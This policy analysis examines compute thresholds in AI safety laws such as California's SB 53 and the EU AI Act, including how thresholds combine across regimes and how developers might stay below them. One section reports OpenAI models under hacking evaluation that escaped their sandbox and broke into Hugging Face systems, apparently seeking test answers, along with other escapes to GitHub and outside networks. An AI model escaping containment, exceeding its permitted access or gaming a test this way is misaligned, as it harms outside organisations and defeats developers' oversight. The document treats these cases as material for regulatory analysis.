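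Counts of known models cannot settle the matter. In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* projected ten models above 10^26 by 2026. A year later, in the count that CSIS cites, Epoch knew of only three, with around fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26. One explanation is that secrecy keeps some models out of the explorer in Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. Another, which McCandlish's statement supports, is that some of the models outsiders expected to be above the threshold were below it.

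A lower threshold could capture any frontier models that fall below 10^26 FLOP, but it will soon cover a great many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 foundation models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and Epoch projects more than 200 above 10^26 by 2030. A few large companies may develop many of these models, so a condition based on company size could keep the number of regulated companies manageable even as the number of models grew.

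A lower threshold would not catch every model that causes concern. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points to the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose latest models at the time fell below California's threshold. US government tests found them far easier to hijack, or to prompt into breaking their safety rules, than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens with 37 billion active parameters, which by the usual formula is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so it was below Europe's threshold too. The tests show that training compute does not indicate how carefully a developer has protected its model. They did not measure how dangerous the models' abilities were, and weak safeguards matter less in a model that cannot do much harm.

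Compute still separates the leading developers from almost everyone else, because only a company with a lot of hardware can train several models above 10^25. It is much less reliable for ranking the leading developers' own models, but a threshold of 10^26 now depends on that ranking. This favours a lower threshold with a size condition over the present American figure, and is a strong reason against 10^27. If McCandlish is right, most of the Claude models of 2026 would have used at most a tenth of the compute needed to reach 10^27. Publishing each model's training compute would show which explanation of Anthropic's figures is correct, but SB 53 does not require developers to do so.

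Governor Newsom made a similar argument when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, writing that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security". A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold. The legislature had already narrowed SB 53 by raising the revenue cutoff from $100 million to $500 million and excluding foundation models below the compute threshold, according to the California Assembly's analysis.

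### Why SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face incident

The law's first serious test came in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well some of its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out attacks. The models escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently because they had inferred that it might hold the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own models, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

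OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July, but SB 53 did not oblige it to report anything. State officials said that the hack did not meet the act's reporting threshold, as Pho (2026) recounts in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. That threshold has nothing to do with compute. It is the definition of a critical safety incident, which has four parts in the text of the act in AGORA:

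| What counts as a critical safety incident | Did the break-in qualify? |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a frontier model's parameters, changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results | No, because there was no reported injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | No, because the damage was nowhere near 50 casualties or $1 billion |
| A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury | No, because there was no reported injury |
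| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk | Open to argument |

KQED gives two reasons why the act did not apply: its focus on death, injury and catastrophic harm, and an exclusion for safety tests. The first reason rules out three of the four parts. The second is less certain. The exclusion appears only in the fourth part and covers tests designed to make a model deceive its developer. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, and did not ask the models to leave the test environment. A lawyer could therefore argue that the exclusion doesn't apply, but would still have to show that the models used deception against OpenAI and that their behaviour showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Exploiting a software flaw is not obviously deception.

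The incident was not outside the law merely because at least one of the models was unreleased. SB 53 defines a frontier model by its training, and release matters mainly for the transparency report. The state's incident reporting form must include a question about whether the incident involved internal use. The law has a smaller gap for models still in training. It defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so a model that has used 6 × 10^25 of a planned 2 × 10^26 operations may not yet qualify, although its developer already counts as a frontier developer.

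The compute threshold was not decisive either. If the models had used less than 10^26 operations, none of the four parts could have applied, because all of them concern frontier models. If the models had used more, the first three would still not have applied, because there was no harm. Lowering the threshold to 10^25, or removing it, would not have been enough to make the break-in clearly reportable, and legislators would have had to change the definition of an incident.

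The act did require OpenAI to plan for this kind of event. A large developer's framework must describe how the company manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. But if a model does so and nobody is hurt, the developer may not have to report the incident to the state. The yearly incident summaries that the Office of Emergency Services must publish from January 2027 could therefore omit the best-known loss of control so far.

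California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, calling its conduct a public nuisance and its safety promises deceptive (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI answered that the suit seems to single it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. Public nuisance is a general legal claim with no compute threshold, so it can apply to any developer, but a court considers it only after something has gone wrong.

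### What OpenAI and California want to change

In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI as the first major laboratory to ask for changes. OpenAI wants the act to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potentially serious incidents. It also wants stronger security throughout development, so that models cannot get around a company's internal controls.

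OpenAI would define these incidents as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This would fix the main defect by covering the Hugging Face break-in without requiring an injury. But it would probably exclude another incident that OpenAI disclosed the same week, in which an unreleased model escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. Posting to a public site need not expose confidential information, but it is just as clear a sign that the developer has lost control. A better definition would include any unauthorised escape from a test environment, whatever the model does next. Such events would not be numerous enough to overwhelm a regulator. According to Focal News, OpenAI later acknowledged 79 other incidents in which it lost control of models or they gained access to outside networks.

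California's proposals are broader. Newsom ordered a review in September, and the state published the result, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises its recommendations. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies instead of letting them write their own. Independent testers would check models throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would report more kinds of safety incident and prepare verified ways to shut a model down, and the state could order a shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement.

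Like OpenAI's request, these recommendations would cover more kinds of incident and require controls before a model's release. The governor's list contains no new compute figure, but its scope, "all AI companies", is the widest anyone has proposed. Taken literally, it would apply the baseline to a five-person firm that adapts someone else's small model, which is where Sacks's objection about fixed costs is strongest. The state could avoid this by keeping the baseline very light and reserving independent testing for large developers or models above a threshold. Ziosi and colleagues treat the choice of which companies to cover as one of the first decisions California must make to put SB 53 into practice.

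The recommendations need legislation. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on it when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Newsom has also asked Congress to adopt California's framework or treat it as a minimum that states may exceed.

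## How should the thresholds of several regimes be combined?

A developer can be above one threshold and below another, so legislators need a rule for deciding whether it has duties. They need one even within a single law if it sets thresholds for both a model's training compute and its developer's revenue.

### Joining two tests with "and" or "or"

To be a large frontier developer under California's SB 53, a company must exceed 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. The bill had only the compute test until July 2025, when a committee added a revenue test to avoid burdening smaller start-ups, according to the California Assembly's analysis. Adding a second test narrows a law if companies must meet both, and widens it if meeting either is enough.

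The table applies both versions to four invented companies, using California's two numbers.

| Company | Training compute | Revenue | Compute and revenue | Compute or revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, above the compute threshold | 2 × 10^26 | $2 billion | Duties | Duties |
| Small, above the compute threshold | 2 × 10^26 | $40 million | No duties | Duties |
| Large, below the compute threshold | 2 × 10^25 | $2 billion | No duties | Duties |
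| Small, below the compute threshold | 2 × 10^25 | $40 million | No duties | No duties |

An "and" test does not cover a start-up with a powerful model. An "or" test does, but it also covers any rich company that has trained a model, including a supermarket chain with a modest customer service chatbot. An "or" test therefore also needs a minimum amount of training compute, such as the EU's 10^23 FLOP for general-purpose models.

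SB 53 limits the harm from joining thresholds with "and" by using compute alone for its lighter category, so the start-up in the table must still report serious incidents. The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act would have exempted the start-up because, as the Future of Privacy Forum points out, the draft required revenue above $50 million even for the lighter category.

Whether a law joins its tests with "and" or "or" also affects how its threshold changes as computing gets cheaper. California's vetoed SB 1047 and the first version of New York's RAISE Act covered models that had used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. By Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate of $70 million for 10^26 operations, $100 million paid for about 1.4 × 10^26. If the price has halved since then, it now pays for about 2.9 × 10^26, so the effective threshold would have doubled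 with no change to the law's text. A separate Illinois bill, SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, joins the same two tests with "or". Its compute threshold stays at 10^26 however cheap computing becomes, and the cost test matters only for runs that cost more than $100 million without exceeding 10^26 operations.

An "and" test, which requires every threshold to be met, can still cover small models if one threshold is low. A Michigan bill that CSIS describes would cover a model with a compute cost above $5 million if its developer had also spent more than $100 million on models in the past 12 months. The bill would therefore cover a large laboratory's distilled model with a compute cost of $6 million, but not a start-up's only model with the same compute cost.

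### Four ways to combine regimes

Between regimes, legislators have four main options, and the last of them comes in two forms.

| Arrangement | Who decides whether a developer has duties | What a developer could gain by choosing | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every regime applies separately | Each regime, for itself | Nothing, unless it leaves a market | Duplicated work |
| The strictest threshold governs everywhere | The regime with the lowest threshold | Nothing, if the rule ignores where the developer sells | Other regimes lose control over whom they cover |
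| Deemed compliance | Each regime, but a badly drafted clause hands the decision to the accepted regime | Easier duties, or none | Regulators must compare laws and keep the comparison current |
| Preemption as a minimum | Congress, and any state that goes further | Nothing | Some duplicated work remains |
| Preemption as a maximum | Congress | Nothing alone, though developers can lobby together | States can no longer experiment |

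Each regime currently applies its own threshold separately, and the cost of this is easy to exaggerate. Suppose a developer loses control of a model, somebody dies, and the incident must be reported everywhere. South Korea requires a report within 24 hours, New York and Illinois within 72 hours, the EU's Code of Practice within ten days, and California within 15 days. The developer can meet all five deadlines by writing one report on the first day and adapting it for each authority. Illinois's yearly audit costs much more, but the developer pays for only one a year because no other state requires an audit.

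### Following the strictest threshold

Currently, the developer of a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP has safety duties for it only in the EU. If the EU, South Korea and the three American states agreed to apply the lowest of their thresholds, the developer would have duties in all five places.

If such an agreement counted only the thresholds in markets where the developer sells, a company that stopped selling in Europe could escape its duties in California as well, which would make leaving Europe more attractive than it is now. If the agreement counted the thresholds of all five members regardless of where the developer sells, leaving Europe would free the company only from its European duties.

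But legislatures have good reasons to refuse. If one member lowered its threshold to 10^24, Illinois would have to require audits of many more companies without having voted for it. If the strictest threshold became outdated, nobody could raise it without persuading that member. SB 53 is more cautious, because international thresholds inform California's yearly review but do not bind its legislature.

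The strictest threshold is better suited to sharing information. California could require any developer that notifies the European Commission of a model to send the state a copy of the notification. This would be almost no extra work for the developer, and California would learn about models between the two thresholds without regulating them.

### When to accept another regime's rules

Deemed compliance saves work by letting a developer satisfy one law by complying with another. It is safe only if that other law is at least as strict and covers the model in question.

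SB 3444 lacks those conditions. The bill would shield a developer from liability for catastrophic harm that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided that it published a safety protocol, followed it, and published a transparency report. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under the EU's AI Act, or by signing an agreement that gives a federal agency access to its models for evaluation. The bill does not require the developer to act on the agency's findings, so most developers would presumably prefer the agreement to the European requirements. Nothing in the enacted laws comes as close to letting developers choose a lenient regime.

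SB 3444 also accepts compliance with another state's "substantially similar" framework. Suppose a developer spends $110 million on a training run of 9 × 10^25 operations. SB 3444 would count the model as a frontier model because of its cost, but SB 53 would not, because it used too little compute. The developer could argue that it complies with SB 53, which requires nothing of it, and that Illinois must therefore treat it as compliant too. A court might well reject this argument, but drafters can prevent it by accepting compliance with another regime only for models that regime covers. The federal-compliance clause in SB 53 has no such express condition, so officials would have to read one into the words "substantially equivalent".

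Strictness is harder to judge than coverage, because one law can be stricter than another on one duty and laxer on the next. The draft Great American AI Act set the same deadline for reporting an incident as California, but a laxer one than New York and Illinois. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, its definition of an incident was broader than the states' because it did not require anyone to have suffered harm. The definition was also narrower in one respect, since it left out models that deceive their developers. An official comparing the draft as a whole with a state law could therefore defend calling either one stricter.

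Regulators can avoid this difficulty by comparing the laws duty by duty and accepting a federal rule only where it is at least as strict. California and New York come close to this, because their clauses apply only to incident reporting. Illinois's clause covers the whole act. In the version the state Senate passed, published by the Illinois General Assembly, a federal rule must match the state's on incident reporting, audits and how it addresses catastrophic risk, but none of the conditions covers whistleblower protection. A developer is deemed compliant only "to the extent" that it meets the federal standard. This may preserve the whistleblower rules, but listing them separately would be clearer. The signed act keeps the clause, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

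New York adds a safeguard that requires little extra work. Under the New York State Senate's text, a developer that follows the federal rule must send New York a copy of each incident report when it sends the original to the federal authorities. New York's officials can then see whether the federal rule produces the reports they expected, and withdraw their approval of the rule if it no longer meets the conditions.

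### Preemption as a minimum or a maximum

A federal maximum would remove duplicated work among the states. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the trade group is asking Congress for a single rulebook. The benefit to frontier developers would be modest today because California, New York and Illinois have already created what Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls "a de facto national compliance standard". The benefit would grow if more states passed laws that differed from those three states' laws.

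A maximum would also end a process of revision that has worked fairly well. Where the laws of California and New York differed, Illinois generally chose the more robust version, according to DLA Piper (2026). Illinois also added an audit requirement. The federal draft of June 2026 included audits too, with a licensing system for auditors, and Virginia has ordered a study of a similar scheme. State legislators have also learned which ideas lack support. CSIS notes that SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and that none of the newer bills it compares from California, Illinois, Michigan and New York includes this requirement.

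*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) makes a strong case for federal rules but opposes broad preemption. Illinois gave its officials no explicit power to write detailed auditing rules. In California, xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its practices only cursorily, and the state cannot realistically demand more. The Commerce Department has far more experience writing technical rules, and under the draft it could have set a minimum quality for these documents. But Congress could give the department that power in a law that lets states go further, so the argument supports federal standards but does not justify making them a maximum.

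Bullock would accept what he calls one-to-one preemption, in which Congress displaces state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports only by enacting robust federal rules on the same subjects. The draft's three-year limit on state laws went further. Bullock argues that courts would probably look at a law's practical effect, so the limit could apply to a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material. The limit would also have blocked any new state laws on AI development in 2027, 2028 and 2029, when legislators may know much more about the risks.

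Congress has overridden state laws more narrowly before. LawAI, the institute where Bullock works, explains that the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 displaced state laws on airlines' "rates, routes, or services", while the AI moratorium proposed in 2025 would have covered almost any law regulating AI. The Senate removed the moratorium from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. A later Senate draft offered more in exchange for overriding state laws. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), it would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models.

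States can also weaken their own laws. SB 3444 would stop applying as soon as the federal government adopted "overlapping requirements" for frontier developers. The bill does not require the federal rules to be as strict, so a federal duty to file a one-page summary might be enough to displace the state law.

### The Basel rule for several credit ratings

Bank regulators have a rule for combining conflicting assessments. A bank must hold more capital against riskier loans, so regulators give each loan a risk weight. A $100 million loan with a weight of 50% counts as $50 million in the capital calculation. Many countries let banks derive the weight from the borrower's credit ratings, and the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Standardised approach* explains what to do when the ratings differ. With two ratings, the bank uses the worse one. With three or more, it takes the two best and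 uses the worse of those.

| Risk weights implied by the ratings | Weight that applies |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 50% and 100% | 100% |
| 20%, 50% and 100% | 50% |
| 20%, 20% and 100% | 20% |
| 20%, 50%, 100% and 150% | 50% |

When there is more than one rating, the second-lowest weight applies. A single favorable rating therefore can't determine how much capital the bank holds, but two can, however many other agencies disagree. For two or three ratings, this is the same rule that allowed a Fitch rating to help American bond issuers but never hurt them.

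The framework also requires a bank to use its chosen agencies consistently. It may not "cherry-pick" ratings or switch agencies arbitrarily, so it cannot consult a third agency only for the loans that agency rates generously. EU rules reproduced by Better Regulation apply the same principle to securitisations (pools of loans sold in layers), so a bank may not use one agency's ratings for some layers and another's for the rest. These rules do not stop a borrower from paying for an extra rating from an agency that the bank already uses.

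Only part of the Basel rule suits compute thresholds. With just the European and Californian thresholds, the stricter one would apply, as in the rule for two ratings. Adding South Korea, New York and Illinois would give one threshold of 10^25 and four of 10^26. The two most lenient would both be 10^26, so the European threshold would have no effect. Any two governments with lenient thresholds could override all the others in this way. The Basel rule also treats each rating as a separate opinion about the borrower, whereas most of these thresholds are copied from one executive order.

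The Basel rule works better where several people assess the same model. At present, a developer with two reasonable estimates of a model's compute, one on each side of the European threshold, can use the lower estimate. The rule for two ratings would require it to use the higher one and notify the Commission. The ban on cherry-picking would also require it to use the same methods for all its models and with every regulator.

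### One measure with several thresholds

AI regulators could agree on how to count training compute while keeping their own thresholds, just as two countries can both measure speed in kilometres per hour and set different speed limits. Such an agreement is easier to negotiate than a common threshold, because no government has to regulate more or fewer companies than it wants to.

The same model can currently have two compute totals, because only the European guidelines clearly count the compute used to generate private training data. A developer might report 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP in Europe and argue in California that its total is 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP. If both regimes counted compute the same way, the developer would report the same figure to each, and each regulator would compare it with its own threshold.

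A shared method would also make a single filing possible. California, New York and Illinois require almost the same contents in an incident report: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, and a short description. The developer could submit one form within 72 hours, and a common portal could pass it to each authority. A similar form for new models could include the compute total, how it was calculated, and the revenue of the developer's affiliates.

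Regulators would also need legal power to exchange the information they receive. New York's office may pass incident reports to "other governmental entities" at its discretion, which seems broad enough to include California or the European Commission. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has a narrower list of recipients, made up of the legislature, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies". The list does not clearly include foreign regulators, so California might need an amendment before it could share reports with them. Any agreement would have to protect trade secrets and security information after a report left the state that received it.

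Governments have taken some steps in this direction. In June 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) advised that states could pioneer new policies while harmonising them to reduce compliance costs. SB 53 followed in September, and OpenAI welcomed it as a "critical path toward harmonization" with the federal government (Tech Policy Press, *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*). When Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December, she said it created a "unified benchmark" with California (Andrews, *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*). New York and Illinois have since copied California's rule for counting compute. All three states also let developers include the transparency report in a larger document, such as the model card they already publish with a new model, so one document can satisfy all three.

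These steps have produced common wording and some common documents, but no common filing. Each state still requires developers to report incidents to its own authorities, and the clauses that allow outside rules to be accepted apply only to federal rules. The shared rule for counting compute also does not settle the difficult cases.

The main objection to a shared method is that every regulator would make the same mistake. Suppose they all agreed to leave out the teacher model's compute when counting the compute of a distilled student. A student trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP would then be below both the European and American thresholds, even if its teacher had used 2 × 10^26. Several thresholds would not help, because every regulator would start from the same low figure. If the regulators used different methods, one of them might notice the model.

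Regulators could keep most of that protection by sharing the components of the compute count as well as the total. The common form would list the original training run, later training, generated data and any teacher model on separate lines. Europe could then leave out the teacher model while California included it, using the same records. If one regulator's way of counting caught dangerous models that the others missed, the others could recalculate their totals without asking developers for new information. Developers would have to disclose more than they do now, so the regulators would need to keep the breakdown confidential.

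The method would also need an agreed amendment procedure, because a mistake could last for years if correcting it required unanimous consent. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that policymakers be able to replace a measure as well as change its threshold. Under a shared method, each regulator could keep that power for its own law and still supply the common data to the others.

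## How can a threshold be built so that staying just below it gains little?

Even if every regulator counts training compute the same way, a developer can stay under a threshold by training slightly less. Bommasani and colleagues attribute the problem to thresholds sorting developers into separate groups when most risks vary continuously. A model trained with 1.01 × 10^26 operations is hardly more dangerous than one trained with 0.99 × 10^26, but its developer may have to do millions of dollars' worth of extra work.

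### When it pays to train less

Let T be the threshold and C the compute that a developer would use if there were no law. V(C) is the profit it expects from the resulting model after paying for the computing, K is the cost of the duties that begin at T, and F is the cost of changing its plans. The developer gains by cutting back to T if

V(C) − V(T) + F < K.

Suppose that each doubling of compute adds $50 million to a model's profit, that the duties cost $12 million, and that replanning a run costs $2 million. A developer that had planned to use 1.1 × 10^26 operations would lose $6.9 million in profit by stopping at the 10^26 threshold. Replanning raises the loss to $8.9 million, which is still less than the $12 million it saves, so it cuts back. A developer that had planned to use 1.2 × 10^26 would lose $13.2 million even before replanning, so it trains as planned. Cutting back and complying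 cost the same for a developer that had planned to use about 1.15 × 10^26.

The table shows what happens if legislators split the same $12 million of duties equally among two or three thresholds and keep the highest at 10^26.

| Number of thresholds | Cost that begins at each | Planned runs that developers cut back to 10^26 | Affected range, all thresholds together |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | $12 million | Up to 1.15 × 10^26 | 0.20 doublings |
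| Two | $6 million | Up to 1.06 × 10^26 | 0.16 doublings |
| Three | $4 million | Up to 1.03 × 10^26 | 0.12 doublings |

If each doubling of compute contained the same number of planned runs, 40% fewer developers would cut back with three thresholds than with one. With six thresholds of $2 million each, nobody would cut back, because replanning would cost as much as it saved.

This result depends on the replanning cost. Without it, the affected range would total 0.24 doublings regardless of the number of thresholds. Dividing the duties would still help, because developers would make smaller cuts in compute and escape fewer duties. With three thresholds, a developer that stopped at 10^26 would avoid $4 million of duties but still face the other $8 million.

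The dollar figures are invented. In practice, K includes compliance costs and anything else a developer fears from regulation, such as a delayed launch or an order to withdraw the model. Reducing the paperwork alone may therefore not remove the incentive to stay just below the threshold.

### Duties that rise in steps

In the EU, the documentation and copyright duties begin at about 10^23 FLOP, but all the systemic-risk duties begin at 10^25. In California, a company with more than $500 million in revenue takes on nearly all the duties with its first frontier model. Either regime could require incident reports and basic tests at a lower threshold and keep the most expensive duties for a higher one.

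Some costs can start at zero at the threshold and rise with the compute used. New York, for example, charges large developers for a share of the cost of supervision. If the state charged $100,000 for every 10^25 operations above 10^26, a developer would owe $10,000 for a model trained with 1.01 × 10^26 operations and $2 million for one trained with 3 × 10^26. A developer just above the threshold would have little reason to cut back, because doing so would save so little.

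Other duties are hard to divide. An auditor has to learn how a company works whether its model is 1% or 100% above the threshold, and if a company protects its parameters against only half of the likely thieves, the other half can still steal them. One fairly large jump in cost will therefore remain. It mostly affects companies approaching the threshold for the first time, since a company that already has a safety framework and an auditor can extend them to its next model for less.

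### Notification below the main threshold

Developers have no reason to redesign a training run to avoid a notification that costs $10,000. Regulators can therefore require notification well below the main threshold and learn about the models between the two thresholds. The US Treasury's investment rule works this way, requiring notification from 10^23 operations and prohibiting investments above 10^25, but no frontier safety law does.

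In the EU, a provider may have to notify the European Commission of a model above 10^25 FLOP before training ends, but a provider that plans to stop at 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP does not have to notify it.

A lower notification threshold also makes it easier to tell why a developer has not notified the state. Bommasani and colleagues warn that a policy may fail if companies alone decide whether it applies to them, and cite earlier AI policy in New York that led to "widespread null compliance". If California required notification only above 10^26, it could not tell whether a developer that sent no notice was really at 9.5 × 10^25 or had miscounted and crossed the threshold. If it required notification from 10^25, the same developer would have to undercount its compute by a factor of nearly ten to conclude that it was exempt, and outsiders could detect an error that large even with rough estimates.

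Notifications are useful only if somebody reads them, and a threshold ten times lower would send the Commission's small evaluation unit many more filings about harmless models. Developers may also treat a notification as the first stage of an investigation, in which case they will behave as if it cost much more than $10,000.

### Presumption and designation in the EU

The European threshold determines who has to prove whether a model belongs in the systemic risk category. The category covers models with "high-impact capabilities", which the AI Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and models that the Commission judges equivalent. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has these capabilities unless the provider disproves it, while for a model below the threshold the Commission has to make the case.

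A provider that wants to rebut the presumption sends its arguments with its notification, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. The Commission's guidelines ask for evidence such as actual or forecast benchmark results. The Commission will also consider how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold, and will accept only arguments that "manifestly" call the presumption into question. A provider can't rebut the presumption by pointing to its safeguards, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses risks the provider has to manage.

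The developer of a mediocre model has less reason to stay under the threshold if rebuttal is possible. If the leading models use around 10^27 FLOP, a provider at 1.1 × 10^25 can reasonably argue that its model is not among the most advanced. But it must carry out all the duties while it waits for the Commission's answer, and Article 52 sets no deadline for that answer. A deadline of, say, 60 days would make rebuttal more useful to small companies.

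The Commission can use its power of designation to add a model below the threshold to the category, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Bommasani and colleagues list the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the number of parameters, the size of the data set, the cost and energy use of training, benchmark results, and reach, such as 10,000 registered business users. A distilled model with modest training compute and excellent benchmark results could therefore qualify.

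In the earlier example, a developer that expected a 50% chance of designation would expect to save only $6 million of the $12 million by stopping at the threshold. It would cut back only if it had planned to use less than about 1.06 times the threshold, the same limit as with two thresholds that each add $6 million in costs.

One weakness of designation is that the duties begin only when the Commission informs the provider, so a developer that stays below 10^25 for nine months before the Commission acts saves nine months of compliance costs. A provider that conceals that it has crossed the threshold is worse off, because its duties run from the moment the model qualified and the Commission can fine it for failing to notify. A provider whose model is designated below the threshold must wait six months before asking for a reassessment, and then needs new reasons.

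In the Act's first reported enforcement test, the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). It is unclear whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. The case gives little indication of how readily the Commission would designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk.

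The EU's Digital Markets Act offers a better precedent, because it also combines numerical presumptions with a power to designate services that fall below them. Apple's iPad operating system had enough business users to meet the Act's threshold but too few ordinary users. The Commission opened an investigation in September 2023 and designated the system in April 2024. This shows that the Commission is willing to designate a service that misses a threshold, but an investigation of nearly eight months would last for much of an AI model's commercial life.

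### A ban on splitting

Article 13 of the Digital Markets Act forbids companies from dividing their services, by contract, technical design or any other means, to get under the Act's quantitative thresholds. The Commission can still designate a company that does this as a gatekeeper. An AI law could likewise forbid developers from dividing a training run, a model or a business to avoid a compute threshold. If a developer booked a third of its training as the work of a nominally separate company, that third would then still count toward the threshold.

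The phrase "in order to" makes the rule hard to enforce. A company that distils a small model from a large one can truthfully say that small models are cheaper to run, and a regulator would need internal messages or similar evidence to prove another motive. Defining the regulated product broadly avoids this problem. Apple argued that Safari was three browsers, one each for the iPhone, the iPad and the Mac, and that only the iPhone version was large enough to count. The Commission treated them as a single browser without having to show that Apple had divided them to escape the law.

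A ban on splitting also has no effect on a developer that uses less compute. The ban helps keep the compute count accurate, but the law still needs steps or designation to cover a developer whose true count is 9.9 × 10^25, just under 10^26.

### Adding up affiliates and training runs

SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue but not their compute. Suppose one subsidiary trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and a sister company continues the training with another 6 × 10^25. The total is 1.2 × 10^26, but each company could argue that it used only half of that. The attorney general might persuade a court to treat them as one developer, but the legislature could settle the matter by extending the affiliate rule to compute. The EU's guidelines come closer to this, because they attribute work done on a provider's behalf to the provider.

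The same problem arises when a model is trained in stages. Heim and Koessler would count only the first large run. They argue that later training usually adds about 1% to the compute, and at most 14% in the cases they knew of. They also argue that counting it would make developers keep repeating the measurement, and that scaling laws describe only the first run. They accept, however, that improvements made after the first run can help a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20. Their rule would be simpler, but it would reopen the fine-tuning loophole that California, New York and the EU have closed by counting later training too.

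When one company builds on an unrelated company's model, counting all the compute together could make a small firm responsible for a much larger company's training run. The vetoed SB 1047 addressed this with a separate threshold for the added work. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, fine-tuning a covered model would have created a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The European threshold is instead one third of the compute used to train the original model. If that was 3 × 10^26 FLOP, a company could add up to 10^26 in Europe before it normally became the provider, but less than a third as much under SB 1047. A fixed figure is easier to apply because the company doesn't need to know how much compute the original took.

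Legislators could also apply a threshold to the total compute a developer uses for training in a year. A company with five models at 5 × 10^25 would then have a total of 2.5 × 10^26, and dividing its work among more models wouldn't lower that total. Bommasani and colleagues caution against general measures of company size, such as the number of employees, because these can miss influential AI developers and include established companies that are only experimenting with AI. A yearly total of training compute avoids these problems. But it would also cover a company that trained forty harmless models at 3 × 10^24 each, so it is better suited to triggering a notification than an audit.

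### Records that a regulator can audit

All of these rules rely on an honest count. Firms can underreport, as many in France did when they reported 49 employees while their payroll records showed more. Bommasani and colleagues note that checking training compute may require monitoring the computers developers use.

Good records reduce the fine needed to deter cheating. Suppose a developer can save $12 million in compliance costs by understating its compute. If it has a 20% chance of getting caught, the fine must exceed $60 million for the expected penalty to outweigh the savings. If records raise that chance to 80%, a fine above $15 million is enough. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of global turnover reaches $60 million for a company with $2 billion in turnover. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, so its attorney general would have to prove many violations or rely on the damage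 to the company's reputation.

SB 53 already requires developers that redact a published document to keep the redacted information for five years. A similar rule could require developers to keep chip logs, cloud bills and a list of training runs. It should begin at the notification threshold, because the developers with the most reason to miscount are those that report totals just below the main threshold. Illinois's yearly audit will not cover them, since it applies only to large developers above 10^26.

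An auditor also needs a standard to check the records against, and the American states' short rule for counting compute is a weaker standard than the European guidelines. Even with a good standard, a regulator has to rely on the developer's own logs if the developer owns its data centres. Electricity bills and chip purchases provide a partial check on those logs.

### Who may move the threshold

Even a well-designed threshold will become outdated, and it isn't obvious whether legislators should then raise or lower it. Heim and Koessler give reasons for both. Better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less compute, which favours a lower threshold. A higher one makes sense if regulators learn that the models just above the threshold are harmless, or if cheaper computing brings many small companies under the rules.

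These reasons can lead to very different thresholds. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. To keep covering the same level of ability, the threshold of 10^26 from October 2023 would have had to fall to about 6 × 10^24 by October 2026. If it had instead risen fourfold a year, in step with the long-run growth of training runs, it would have reached 6.4 × 10^27. The two figures differ by a factor of about a thousand, so it matters who chooses between them, and the choice is as much political as technical.

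| Law | Who can change the threshold | Position |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission by delegated act, unless Parliament or the Council objects | In force |
| SB 53 | The legislature, after yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology | In force |
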